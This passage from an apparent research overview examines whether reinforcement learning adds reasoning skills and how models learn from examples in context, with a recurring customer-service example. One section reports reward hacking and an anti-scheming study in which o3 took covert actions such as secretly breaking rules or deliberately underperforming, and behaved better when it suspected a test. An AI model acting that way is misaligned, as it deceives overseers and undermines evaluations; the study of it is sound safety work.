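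A high pass@k can also come from guessing. Every answer in the AIME mathematics competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. With 256 random guesses per problem, at least one would be correct on about 23 per cent of problems. With a thousand guesses, this rises to about 63 per cent.

### The case that RL only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better on single attempts, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts allowed per problem grew. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did.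 In another run, RL raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

For example, suppose that before RL a model solves problem A in 30 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. After RL, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 drops from nearly 100 per cent to 50. Training rewarded the method that works on A, and the model stopped producing the varied responses that occasionally solved B.

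Yue and colleagues checked whether the starting model had reached its correct answers by guessing. They read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. The results on programming problems, where a lucky guess is close to impossible, followed the same pattern. They also found that the starting model gave high probability to the RL-trained model's responses, although this check used only two competition problems. Unlike the RL-trained models, a model distilled from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept scoring clearly higher than its starting model as $k$ grew.

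Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. Even if RL does only that, it matters a great deal to users, who usually ask once and can't pick the right answer out of 256 attempts. The conclusion is limited to RL as it was done in early 2025, on models of 7 to 32 billion weights and mostly on standard problem sets. The paper leaves open whether much more training would let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

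### Replies from longer training and harder problems

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for problems on which the starting model fails completely. They adapted *Manufactoria*, an old browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for the solutions and wrote new puzzles, so neither could have been in the pretraining data. A model with four billion weights failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in one family.

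Ordinary RL did not improve the model, because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a program passed. This produced a few complete solutions, but the success rate stayed under 1 per cent. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate barely changed for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of problems. They also cite an earlier study, ProRL, in which prolonged RL improved a model on letter puzzles that it had been bad at.

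These results don't rule out the view that RL only sharpens skills the starting model already has. A language model gives every string of text some probability, so no number of failures can prove that a solution was impossible. If the starting model would have solved these puzzles once in 50,000 attempts, the test's 12,800 attempts would probably have missed this, but the 450 training steps, at 768 attempts each, would have produced about seven successes for RL to amplify. The sharpening view is much less interesting, though, if a model "already has" every skill it would show once in 50,000 attempts, because it would then imply very little about what training can achieve.

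Sun and colleagues' recipe doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. The model's earlier practice also mattered. Practice on puzzles about matching colour patterns prepared it for the target family, which is about finding a colour sequence, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about reading the colours as binary numbers did not.

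Another test measured how far learned skills carry over by having the model write programs that simulate bouncing balls. After RL on basic versions, the model wrote correct programs for 70 to 85 per cent of new basic problems, 50 to 75 per cent of slightly harder ones and only a few per cent of the hardest. It solved 60 to 70 per cent of problems that combined two skills it had practised separately, such as a moving box with gravity. On problems that needed a new kind of idea, such as finding a starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever, its success rate stayed near zero.

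In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematics tests from largely the same group, RL was less successful at teaching models to combine skills. It often raised accuracy on individual skills above 69 per cent, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed problems that needed both. Sun and colleagues suggest that programs are easier to combine because the model can put two pieces of code side by side, whereas a mathematical solution may need a new plan. The Portuguese letter to an insurer seems closer to the programming case, since translating, converting currency and setting out tax are separate steps.

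Cai and colleagues used a teacher to help models solve problems that they couldn't solve before. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RL. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The new models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had never solved, but they failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, which left 350 unsolved.

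Results for ordinary RL vary widely around the average. It raised one model's pass@256 score on AIME 2025 from 12.2 to 36.7 per cent, and lowered a different model's score on another test from 73.6 to 55.4. Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. A model that DeepSeek had already distilled for long reasoning solved 16.7 per cent of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts, which is worse than blind guessing and far below the 46.7 per cent of an older, ordinary model. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on response length, may have lowered its score. If so, part of the improvement may come from learning to finish within the limit. In any case, the teacher supplied solutions, so the gain is not evidence about RL alone.

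### What happens when researchers control pretraining

None of these researchers knew exactly what their starting models had learned in pretraining. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* avoids this uncertainty by pretraining models from scratch on generated arithmetic word problems. The models have only 100 million weights, but the researchers knew every type of problem each one had seen. In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems that take 2 to 10 operations to solve.

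On problems in that range, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128, matching what Yue and colleagues found. When RL used problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, pass@128 rose both on those problems and on longer ones. These problems were at what the study calls the model's "edge of competence", and the gains disappeared when the RL problems were too easy or too hard. This explains much of the disagreement. The sceptical results come mostly from standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and the optimistic ones mostly from unusual tasks where the starting model has more to gain.

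Another experiment varied how much of a model's pretraining came from a second setting, such as stories about schools instead of zoos. The model saw only the simplest problems there, those with two operations. When these made up 0.1 per cent of pretraining or less, later RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the second setting. At 1 per cent, these simple examples were enough for RL to succeed, even on problems of 20 operations. For Instella-MoE, 1 per cent of pretraining would be 71 billion tokens, and few subjects have that much text. The threshold surely differs, though, for a large model that has seen thousands of related settings.

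Mid-training can supply such examples. With total computation held fixed, a mixture of mid-training and RL did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than RL alone. Mixtures with little RL had the best single-attempt results on problems just beyond those in pretraining, while mixtures with more RL did best on the longest problems.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, studied how this sharpening works. They gave a model with 1.5 billion weights arithmetic problems in which made-up symbols replaced the numbers. In some problems, the model had to find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest working forwards. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number, which is easiest working backwards. The researchers fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, then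 trained all three with RL on longer problems.

| Solutions in fine-tuning | Accuracy after fine-tuning (2–5 steps) | Accuracy after RL (6–9 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Both, at random | about 80% | at least 95% |

Before RL, the third model chose between methods at random. During RL it learned which method suits which problem, and this accounted for most of its improvement. The other two models each had only one method, and neither discovered the missing one during RL. They got better at using the method they had, but only when the RL problems were harder than the fine-tuning problems.

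This makes "sharpening" sound less trivial. A model that knows two methods and picks one at random isn't much use, and learning when to use each is what a teacher would call understanding. This also suggests using pretraining and demonstrations to supply a variety of methods, and RL to teach the model when to use them. Wexcombe's demonstrations should therefore include both refunding a customer and politely refusing, since RL can only teach the model to choose between responses it sometimes gives.

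Researchers still disagree about whether RL gives a model new skills or only sharpens those it learned in pretraining. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the question unresolved. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes from arithmetic tests that RL changes a model's outputs but barely changes how it represents reasoning errors internally. Controlled experiments suggest that RL mostly sharpens existing skills where pretraining was thorough, and can extend a model's abilities on problems it just barely solves. Nobody has shown RL producing a skill when the model lacked all of its components. However, these experiments use small models. The leading developers run RL on far larger models and many more tasks, but don't publish comparisons of this kind.

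### Breadth, or one skill at a time?

If RL needs problems near the edge of what a model can do, developers need a great many training environments. Patel regards the effort to build them as a bad sign, since people don't rehearse every piece of software before they start a job. Patel argues that if models will soon learn at work as people do, teaching them Excel in advance is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

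Patel accepts that it is more efficient to teach the use of common tools, such as browsers, once in training than again for every customer. But he argues that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that this was easy to train for. Patel replies that nobody will build a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

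Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, answered a version of this objection in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that developers don't try to build an RL environment for every skill, just as they don't try to collect every possible sentence from the web. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and it generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and began to do things it hadn't been taught. Amodei recalled that, given a list of house sizes and prices, such a model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression. He thinks the same is happening with RL, which generalises better as training expands from mathematics competitions to programming and then to many other tasks.

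Patel's inference from what developers buy is weaker than it looks. A company may expect new staff to learn quickly and still train them on the till, because early mistakes cost money. Developers could likewise expect models to generalise and still want reliable Excel skills now. But Amodei's comparison with GPT-2 is an analogy, and he has a commercial interest in it being right. He also concedes that models need trillions of tokens while people need far fewer words, and he calls this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

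The disagreement is about how well a model performs in environments that its developers left out of training. If Amodei is right, training on each new environment should improve performance on tools the model has never used, and developers should need fewer environments for each new tool. The small experiments partly support him. Skills carried over to harder versions of the practiced tasks and to some combinations, and practice on one family of puzzles helped with a related one. But skills transferred poorly when the new task had a different structure, and the biologist's slides might be such a case. Whether a model can learn such skills during use is a separate question.

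### Does trained conduct carry over?

Developers also use post-training to shape conduct, meaning which of its possible responses a model gives. It may admit a mistake or hide it, and follow an inconvenient rule or quietly break it. A capable model can usually do either, so the aim is to change how likely each response is, and the complaint that RL "only" changes probabilities is not a strong objection here. The difficulty is making the change hold in situations that training didn't include.

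RL reinforces whatever earns the reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted. A model that gets credit for correct final answers can learn to reach them through invalid steps, a form of reward hacking. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, adding credit for correct steps raised single-attempt success on long problems by 4 to 5 per cent. Some improvement was to be expected because the test required correct steps, but the model also made fewer structural errors in its reasoning.

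Examples alone can leave the intended lesson unclear. Suppose every demonstration for Wexcombe's assistant shows it refusing a refund after the 30-day limit. The model could learn to refuse late refunds, to refuse all refunds, or to apply the firm's policy. All three fit the demonstrations, but if the policy exempts faulty pumps from the limit, only the third leads the model to grant a late refund for one. Including the reason for each refusal in the demonstrations makes the model more likely to learn to apply the policy.

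OpenAI's deliberative alignment applies this idea by training a model on written rules and teaching it to reason about them before it acts. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined the method with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The rules forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. The researchers then ran 26 evaluations in more than 180 environments unlike the training situations. The rate of covert actions by o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

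So the conduct carried over widely, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this evaluation awareness and more common when they reduced it. Part of the drop may therefore come from models recognising tests, which would not help in ordinary use. The main figures also don't separate the effect of the written reasons from that of the examples.

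In a pass@k test of mathematics, one success in 1,000 attempts at a problem is encouraging, but a single failure of conduct may be enough to do harm. At a rate of 0.4 per cent, the chance of at least one covert action in 1,000 runs is 98 per cent. The rate is presumably lower in everyday work, because the test environments were designed to elicit covert actions, but a popular model also handles far more than 1,000 tasks a day.

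Transfer to tool use is harder because a familiar temptation can look quite different there. Wexcombe's assistant may have learned in chat to admit that it can't find an order. When the refund tool returns an error, the honest response is to leave the refund marked as unpaid, but the error message looks nothing like a customer's question. Measuring transfer would require training a model in one kind of conduct in chat alone, then presenting the same temptation through tools. The gap between Claude Haiku 5.5's results on elections and on hidden instructions doesn't measure transfer, because those tests involve different temptations.

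## How does a model adapt to what is in its context?

### The first demonstration at scale

A language model can pick up a task from a few solved examples in its context, without any change to its weights. This ability, called in-context learning, became widely known through OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 each task in three settings. In the zero-shot setting, the context contained only an instruction. In the one-shot setting, it also contained one solved example, and in the few-shot setting it contained as many as would fit, usually 10 to 100. Researchers call these examples demonstrations, as they do in fine-tuning.

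On TriviaQA, a quiz test, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of questions correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with many. The demonstrations were other quiz questions, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. They probably showed the model what kind of answer to give. More demonstrations also helped when the task was to remove random symbols from a word, and larger models gained more from them.

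Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned tasks from its context or only recognised tasks it had learned in training. They suspected the answer varied by task. Translation must come from pretraining, because a few sentence pairs can't teach a model French, but the model might learn to unscramble words from examples in its context. Later researchers named the two possibilities task learning and task recognition.

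### The Bayesian account

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents stick to a theme. A short biography, for example, usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. It does the same with a list such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", inferring that the list pairs names with nationalities and continuing with "Polish".

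In this account, the model's prediction is an average over tasks. For a list of separate tasks, the formula is

$$p(y\mid C)=\sum_{\tau}p(y\mid\tau,C)\,p(\tau\mid C),\qquad p(\tau\mid C)\propto p(\tau)\,p(C\mid\tau)$$

where $C$ is the context, including the new question, $y$ is a possible answer and $\tau$ is a task. The prior $p(\tau)$ is the weight that training gave the task, and $p(C\mid\tau)$ measures how well the task fits the context. A rare task can therefore win if it fits the context much better than the common ones.

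Suppose a model has to label reviews as positive or negative, and considers only two tasks. The normal task has a prior of 0.99. The flipped task, which calls good reviews negative and bad ones positive, has a prior of 0.01. Each task produces its own label nine times in ten and the opposite label otherwise, so every flipped demonstration is nine times likelier under the flipped task. After $n$ of them, the odds in favour of the flipped task are

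$$\frac{0.01}{0.99}\times 9^{n}$$

| Flipped demonstrations | Odds, flipped to normal | Probability of the flipped task | Probability of a flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 99 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 9 : 99 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 81 : 99 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 729 : 99 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 6,561 : 99 | 98.5% | 89% |

The last column gives the average from the formula. After three demonstrations, for example, it is 0.88 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0.1, or about 0.80. Most of the change happens between the first demonstration and the third.

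If the prior were zero, the odds would stay at zero however often we multiplied them by nine, so no number of demonstrations could move the model to the flipped task. This is why the prior's support matters in the Bayesian account. Xie and colleagues assume in their proof that the prior gives some weight to every task in the family, including the one in the prompt.

The proof also has to account for odd transitions in prompts, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" that no biography would contain. Xie and colleagues show that the model's error still falls to the lowest possible level as demonstrations accumulate, provided that each demonstration reveals more about the task than the odd transitions obscure. Their proof assumes that documents come from a simple random process and that the model fits its training data perfectly. They also trained small networks on artificial documents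 of this kind and found that in-context learning appeared and depended on each document having a theme.

Real models follow the pattern only roughly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a Bayesian formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. As they added demonstrations, the model's behaviour changed slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, much like the last column of the table. The formula's predictions for settings they had left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour. But each extra demonstration counted for less than the one before. The log odds grew with $n^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number estimated from the data, rather than with $n$ as in the worked example.

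*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checked more directly whether language models update their beliefs correctly as evidence arrives, and found that they generally violate Bayes' rule. The two findings are compatible, because a curve can have the right shape without the model getting the sums right. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) allows for this by splitting the error into two parts:

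$$\text{error}=\text{Bayes gap}+\text{posterior variance}$$

The posterior variance is the uncertainty about the task that even an ideal reasoner would still have after reading the context, and it shrinks as the context grows. The Bayes gap is the distance between the actual model and that ideal reasoner. So despite the paper's title, the formula doesn't require a model to approximate Bayesian reasoning well.

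### The algorithmic account

In the algorithmic account, training stores a learning procedure in the network's weights, and the network runs this procedure as it processes the context, using the context as data.

The induction head is the simplest known mechanism by which a model adapts to its context. Most language models are transformers, whose layers contain many small components called attention heads. An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones and carries information forward from those that match. If token A came just before token B earlier in the context, an induction head makes B more likely when A appears again. Suppose a Wexcombe manual mentions a "Pellow valve", a part that no training document names. One head records at "valve" that "Pellow" came just before it. When "Pellow" appears again, an induction head in a later layer matches it to that record and raises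 the probability of "valve", so the model can complete a name it has seen only in the manual.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads do more than copy phrases, and play a major part in in-context learning even in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested their role by switching them off. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then predicted invented sequences no better than chance, and a 3-billion-weight model did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is strong evidence that induction heads matter for predicting sequences of tokens, the task that suits them best, but weaker evidence that they matter for tasks such as labelling reviews.

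In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified two-layer transformer and found that the training time needed for an induction head to appear grows with the square of the context length. Doubling the length of the training contexts would make the head take about four times as long to appear.

In regression experiments, models carry out a more elaborate procedure. Garg, Tsipras and Liang (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained transformers from scratch on lists of numbers instead of text. Each list contained inputs and outputs of a different linear function, and the network had to predict the output for a new input. For example, if the function is $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$, the network is given that (1, 0) produces 3 and (0, 1) produces −2, and must predict that (2, 5) produces −4. On functions it had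 never seen, the network was about as accurate as least squares, the standard statistical method for fitting a line. Other transformers learned decision trees and small neural networks from examples in the same way, and did at least as well as algorithms designed for those tasks.

How could a network with fixed weights fit a line? Several researchers have proposed that it imitates gradient descent, the method that developers use to train models. Start with the guess $w=0$ for the function's coefficients and take one step of size $\eta$ that reduces the squared error on the examples $(x_i,y_i)$. The new guess and its prediction for an input $x$ are

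$$w=\eta\sum_i y_i x_i,\qquad w\cdot x=\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

The prediction adds up the earlier outputs, each weighted by how closely its input matches the new one. Attention heads compute sums of this kind. With $\eta=1$, the two examples above give 3 × 2 + (−2) × 5 = −4, which is correct. One step is enough here because the example inputs are at right angles and have length one. Inputs without these properties may need more steps, which further layers could perform. Although a transformer could make predictions this way, this does not prove that language models do.

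The Bayesian and algorithmic accounts are largely compatible, since the first describes which answer a good predictor would give and the second describes how a network might compute it. For example, if the coefficients come from a bell curve and the examples contain no noise, the Bayesian average and least squares give the same prediction. The accounts predict different answers only when a task lies outside the range of tasks covered in training, where a general procedure might still work but an average over known tasks would not.

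### Recognising a task or learning it

In 2022 and 2023, researchers tried to separate task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in demonstrations. The table illustrates their methods with the review "Lovely coffee, quick delivery".

| Labels | Label for this review | What the demonstrations can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | The task, and which label goes with which review |
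| Random | positive or negative, by chance | The task only |
| Flipped | negative | A rule that contradicts what the labels mean |
| Unrelated | foo | A rule for labels that have no relevant meaning |

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, using two methods of reading off each model's answer. Putting random labels on the demonstrations lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered it by 3 to 16 points for most models. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted labels directly. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the possible labels, the kind of text and the format, which supports the view that models use demonstrations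 to recognize the task.

The models may still have used the pairing of reviews and labels, however. In the worked example, a flipped label multiplies the odds by nine and a correct label divides them by nine. Random labels contain about as many of each, so their effects cancel out and the normal task remains much more likely. A perfect Bayesian choosing between those two tasks would therefore pass Min and colleagues' test while taking every label into account.

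Flipped labels are a better test of whether a model follows its demonstrations, because every label is reversed in the same way. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels in the demonstrations but scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50 per cent. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3 per cent to 22.5 per cent. Small models' accuracy barely changed, and no version of GPT-3 fell clearly below chance. They concluded that only large models can override what they learned about a label in pretraining. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the original labels, large models lost little accuracy and small ones lost a lot.

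They also compared Google's PaLM models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31 per cent, but none of the fine-tuned versions fell below chance. Yet fine-tuning improved results with "foo" and "bar" as labels, by 9.6 per cent for the smallest model. It seems to have made the models better at learning new labels and more reliant on the meanings of familiar ones. This can't be true of all such training, though, because text-davinci-002 is one of OpenAI's instruction-following models.

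Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured both abilities on 16 datasets. They used random labels to measure recognition, and arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols as labels to measure learning. Recognition was present even in models with 350 million weights and hardly improved with size or more demonstrations, while learning improved with both. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-weight OPT model did as well with arbitrary labels as with real ones. Learning improved less on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

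A model that sees good reviews labeled "foo" can already tell good reviews from bad ones, so the only thing it "learns" is the new label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an advanced form of recognition.

### How later work revises the picture

Later studies also find that labels matter, but cast doubt on a clear size threshold. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the flipped-label test on other families of models and also found that larger ones changed their answers more. It describes this as a weakness because wrong labels mislead larger models more easily. But following the demonstrations is a fault only if the user didn't intend the labels.

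*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights, could learn flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a passage. Some of the models were not transformers, but the transformers improved most as demonstrations were added. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes instead that models with 1 to 12 billion weights cannot learn flipped labels. With eight flipped demonstrations, an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 47 to 48 per cent on two sets of reviews, compared with 93 to 94 per cent with correct demonstrations.

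A score near 50 per cent is weak evidence that a model can't learn the flipped rule. One flipped demonstration had lowered the Llama model's sentiment score by only 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40, so more demonstrations might have lowered it further. If the effect of adding demonstrations follows an S-shaped curve, eight may be near the middle. The prompt also included an instruction to classify the sentiment of each review, which contradicted the demonstrations, and the model had to answer within three tokens. A current model that can reason before answering might well detect that the labels are reversed.

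There is better evidence that familiar meanings persist. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) gave Llama and Falcon models as many demonstrations as their contexts allowed. The models usually still did significantly worse with flipped labels than with normal ones. In the worked example, the prior would have stopped mattering after far fewer demonstrations. If each new demonstration counted for less than the one before, that would explain some of the difference between the example and these results.

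For Wexcombe, this suggests avoiding familiar words for unfamiliar categories. If staff use "urgent" for messages that can wait until Monday, a model that learns from tagged examples will probably make more mistakes than if the tag were "K7". Explaining the tag in the instructions should help too, but these experiments tested what models learn from examples, so they don't measure how much.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) found separate attention heads for task recognition and task learning. When the researchers disabled the recognition heads, models no longer recognised which labels the task used. Disabling the learning heads mainly made them choose the wrong label. The study counts induction heads as part of recognition, which is a problem for the view that they are the main evidence that models learn from context. *Investigating the Pre-Training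 Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition were worse at in-context learning.

### Why text teaches models to use context

GPT-3 can learn from examples in its context, although it was not explicitly trained to do so. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) investigated the source of this ability by varying the training data of small networks. The ability appeared when items came in bursts and when the data had many rare classes of item. It was stronger when an item's meaning changed from one place to another.

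In ordinary text, many words are rare overall but cluster within a document, and the same word can mean different things in different documents. A surname that is rare on the web may occur thirty times in one novel. "Sam" may be a plumber in one document and a spaniel in the next, so the previous few lines help the model more than facts about Sam stored in its weights. If every word were common and always meant the same thing, the model could store the answers in its weights and ignore the context. In the first experiments, networks learned either from context or in their weights, but not both. In later experiments, some training data produced both.

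The same study found in-context learning in transformers but not in the older recurrent networks. Xie and colleagues did find it in recurrent networks trained on their artificial documents, so it doesn't always require a transformer. The kind of data seems to matter more consistently than the kind of network.

Adding variety to the training mix can involve a trade-off. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) analyses training mixes with heavy tails, which give unusual tasks more weight. Such a mix makes it easier for a model to identify an unusual task from its context, as the Bayesian formula would suggest. But the model then needs more training data to perform well on new tasks, because its examples are spread over a wider range. The paper's experiments on numerical tasks, including predicting random processes over time, confirmed this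 trade-off.

### What many demonstrations add

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens, which limited it to a few dozen demonstrations of most tasks. Windows are now hundreds of times longer, so users can include hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, which is called many-shot prompting. This takes more computation, since the model has to process all of them.

Whether more demonstrations help depends on what the model lacks. Recognising a task takes only a few. In the worked example, the fourth demonstration takes the flipped task to 98.5 per cent, and a hundred more could add almost nothing. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that 250 to 400 demonstrations were no better than a few on two sets of mathematics problems and one of hard science questions. The models could probably already solve the problems they got right. With very long prompts, they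 also made more formatting mistakes in their answers.

Demonstrations do not make up for facts a model lacks. *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B answered only 23 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly even with 1,024 demonstrations. On another test, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 76 per cent with 256 demonstrations to 73 per cent with 512. The best number of demonstrations varied widely between models and tasks.

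A model's ability to learn from a long list of examples depends on its training. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) tested this on tables, where the model sees labelled rows and has to label a new one. Many demonstrations ought to help most on tasks like this, where the model has to learn a rule from data. Going from 8 to 512 demonstrations improved OpenAI's o3-mini by about 1.8 per cent and GPT-5-mini by about 4.7 per cent. A model with extra pretraining on such tasks improved by more than 15 per cent and kept improving up to 1,024 demonstrations, so the rows contained information that the general models failed to use.

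Language models can get worse at a task when given more good examples of it, which on average would not happen to an ideal Bayesian. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), accuracy rose with the first demonstrations, but as the prompt kept growing it eventually fell below the score with no demonstrations. In one comparison with unusually long demonstrations, using fewer of them to keep the prompt no longer than usual restored most of the lost accuracy, so length itself seems to be part of the problem. In the two-part formula, a longer context reduces the uncertainty about the task, but it can widen the gap between the model and an ideal reasoner by more.

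de Wynter (2026), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does count as learning in the mathematical sense, but generalises poorly to unseen tasks. With enough demonstrations, accuracy depended little on which model he used, how he worded the prompt or how he chose the examples. At Wexcombe, the engineers could therefore start with a dozen solved fault codes, add more only while accuracy on a separate set of codes keeps rising, and spend less time on the wording.

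## Can a model learn from context a task that training never covered?

Researchers study this question by training small transformers from scratch on tasks they generate themselves, usually with lists of numbers like those Garg and colleagues used. Each task in these experiments is a single function, and the researchers know every function the model trained on. Testing a commercial model can't settle the question, because outsiders can't check whether its training data contained a similar task.

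### From remembered tasks to a general method

Garg and colleagues trained their networks on a new function in every list, so memorising functions would not have helped. Real training data contain a limited set of tasks, many of them repeated. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues imitated this by training a transformer on fresh examples of the same $M$ functions throughout. Each function had eight coefficients drawn from a bell curve, and each list held up to 16 noisy examples. They then tested the transformer on new functions with coefficients drawn from the same bell curve.

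Two predictors compete in this setting. One averages the coefficients $w^{(i)}$ of the functions seen in training, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

$$\hat w_{\text{seen}}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} w^{(i)}\,e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{-E_i/2\sigma^2}},\qquad E_i=\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\cdot x_j\big)^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is the Bayesian average over tasks, with an equal prior on each training function and zero on everything else. No predictor does better on the training functions. The other is ridge regression,

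$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

where $X$ holds the example inputs and $y$ their outputs. It is least squares with a slight pull towards zero to guard against noise. It stores no functions at all, and it is the best predictor for functions drawn from the whole bell curve.

Suppose each function has one coefficient, training contained only $-x$ and $x$, and the new function is $2x$. Every example in the context has input 1 and output 2, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. The two predictors estimate the coefficient as follows.

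| Examples in context | Average over seen functions | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.88 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 1.97 |

The average settles on the nearest function it has stored and stays there, however many examples arrive.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformer behaved like the average over seen functions and did badly on new ones. As $M$ grew it moved towards ridge regression, and with tens of thousands of functions it matched ridge regression on functions it had never seen. Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by training for longer on the same functions. Below a value of $M$ between 16,384 and 32,768, extra training pushed the transformer towards the memorised average. Above it, extra training pushed the transformer towards ridge regression. This is odd, because the memorised average has a lower training error. Above the threshold,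 the transformer handled new functions well only because it failed to minimise its own training objective. (The title's "non-Bayesian" refers to a prior over the training functions. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but with a prior over all functions in the bell curve.)

The threshold rose only moderately as the tasks became more complex, from roughly 16,000 functions for 8 coefficients to 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. The space of possible functions grows exponentially, so training didn't need to cover all of it. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 functions, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise them.

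These numbers don't apply to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web text. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest only that language models might also solve tasks quite unlike their training text. The more useful lesson is that, below the threshold, more data about the same tasks made performance on new tasks worse. If that holds for fine-tuning, Wexcombe could make its assistant worse at new kinds of enquiry by training it on more transcripts of the same forty kinds.

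### General prediction can come first and then disappear

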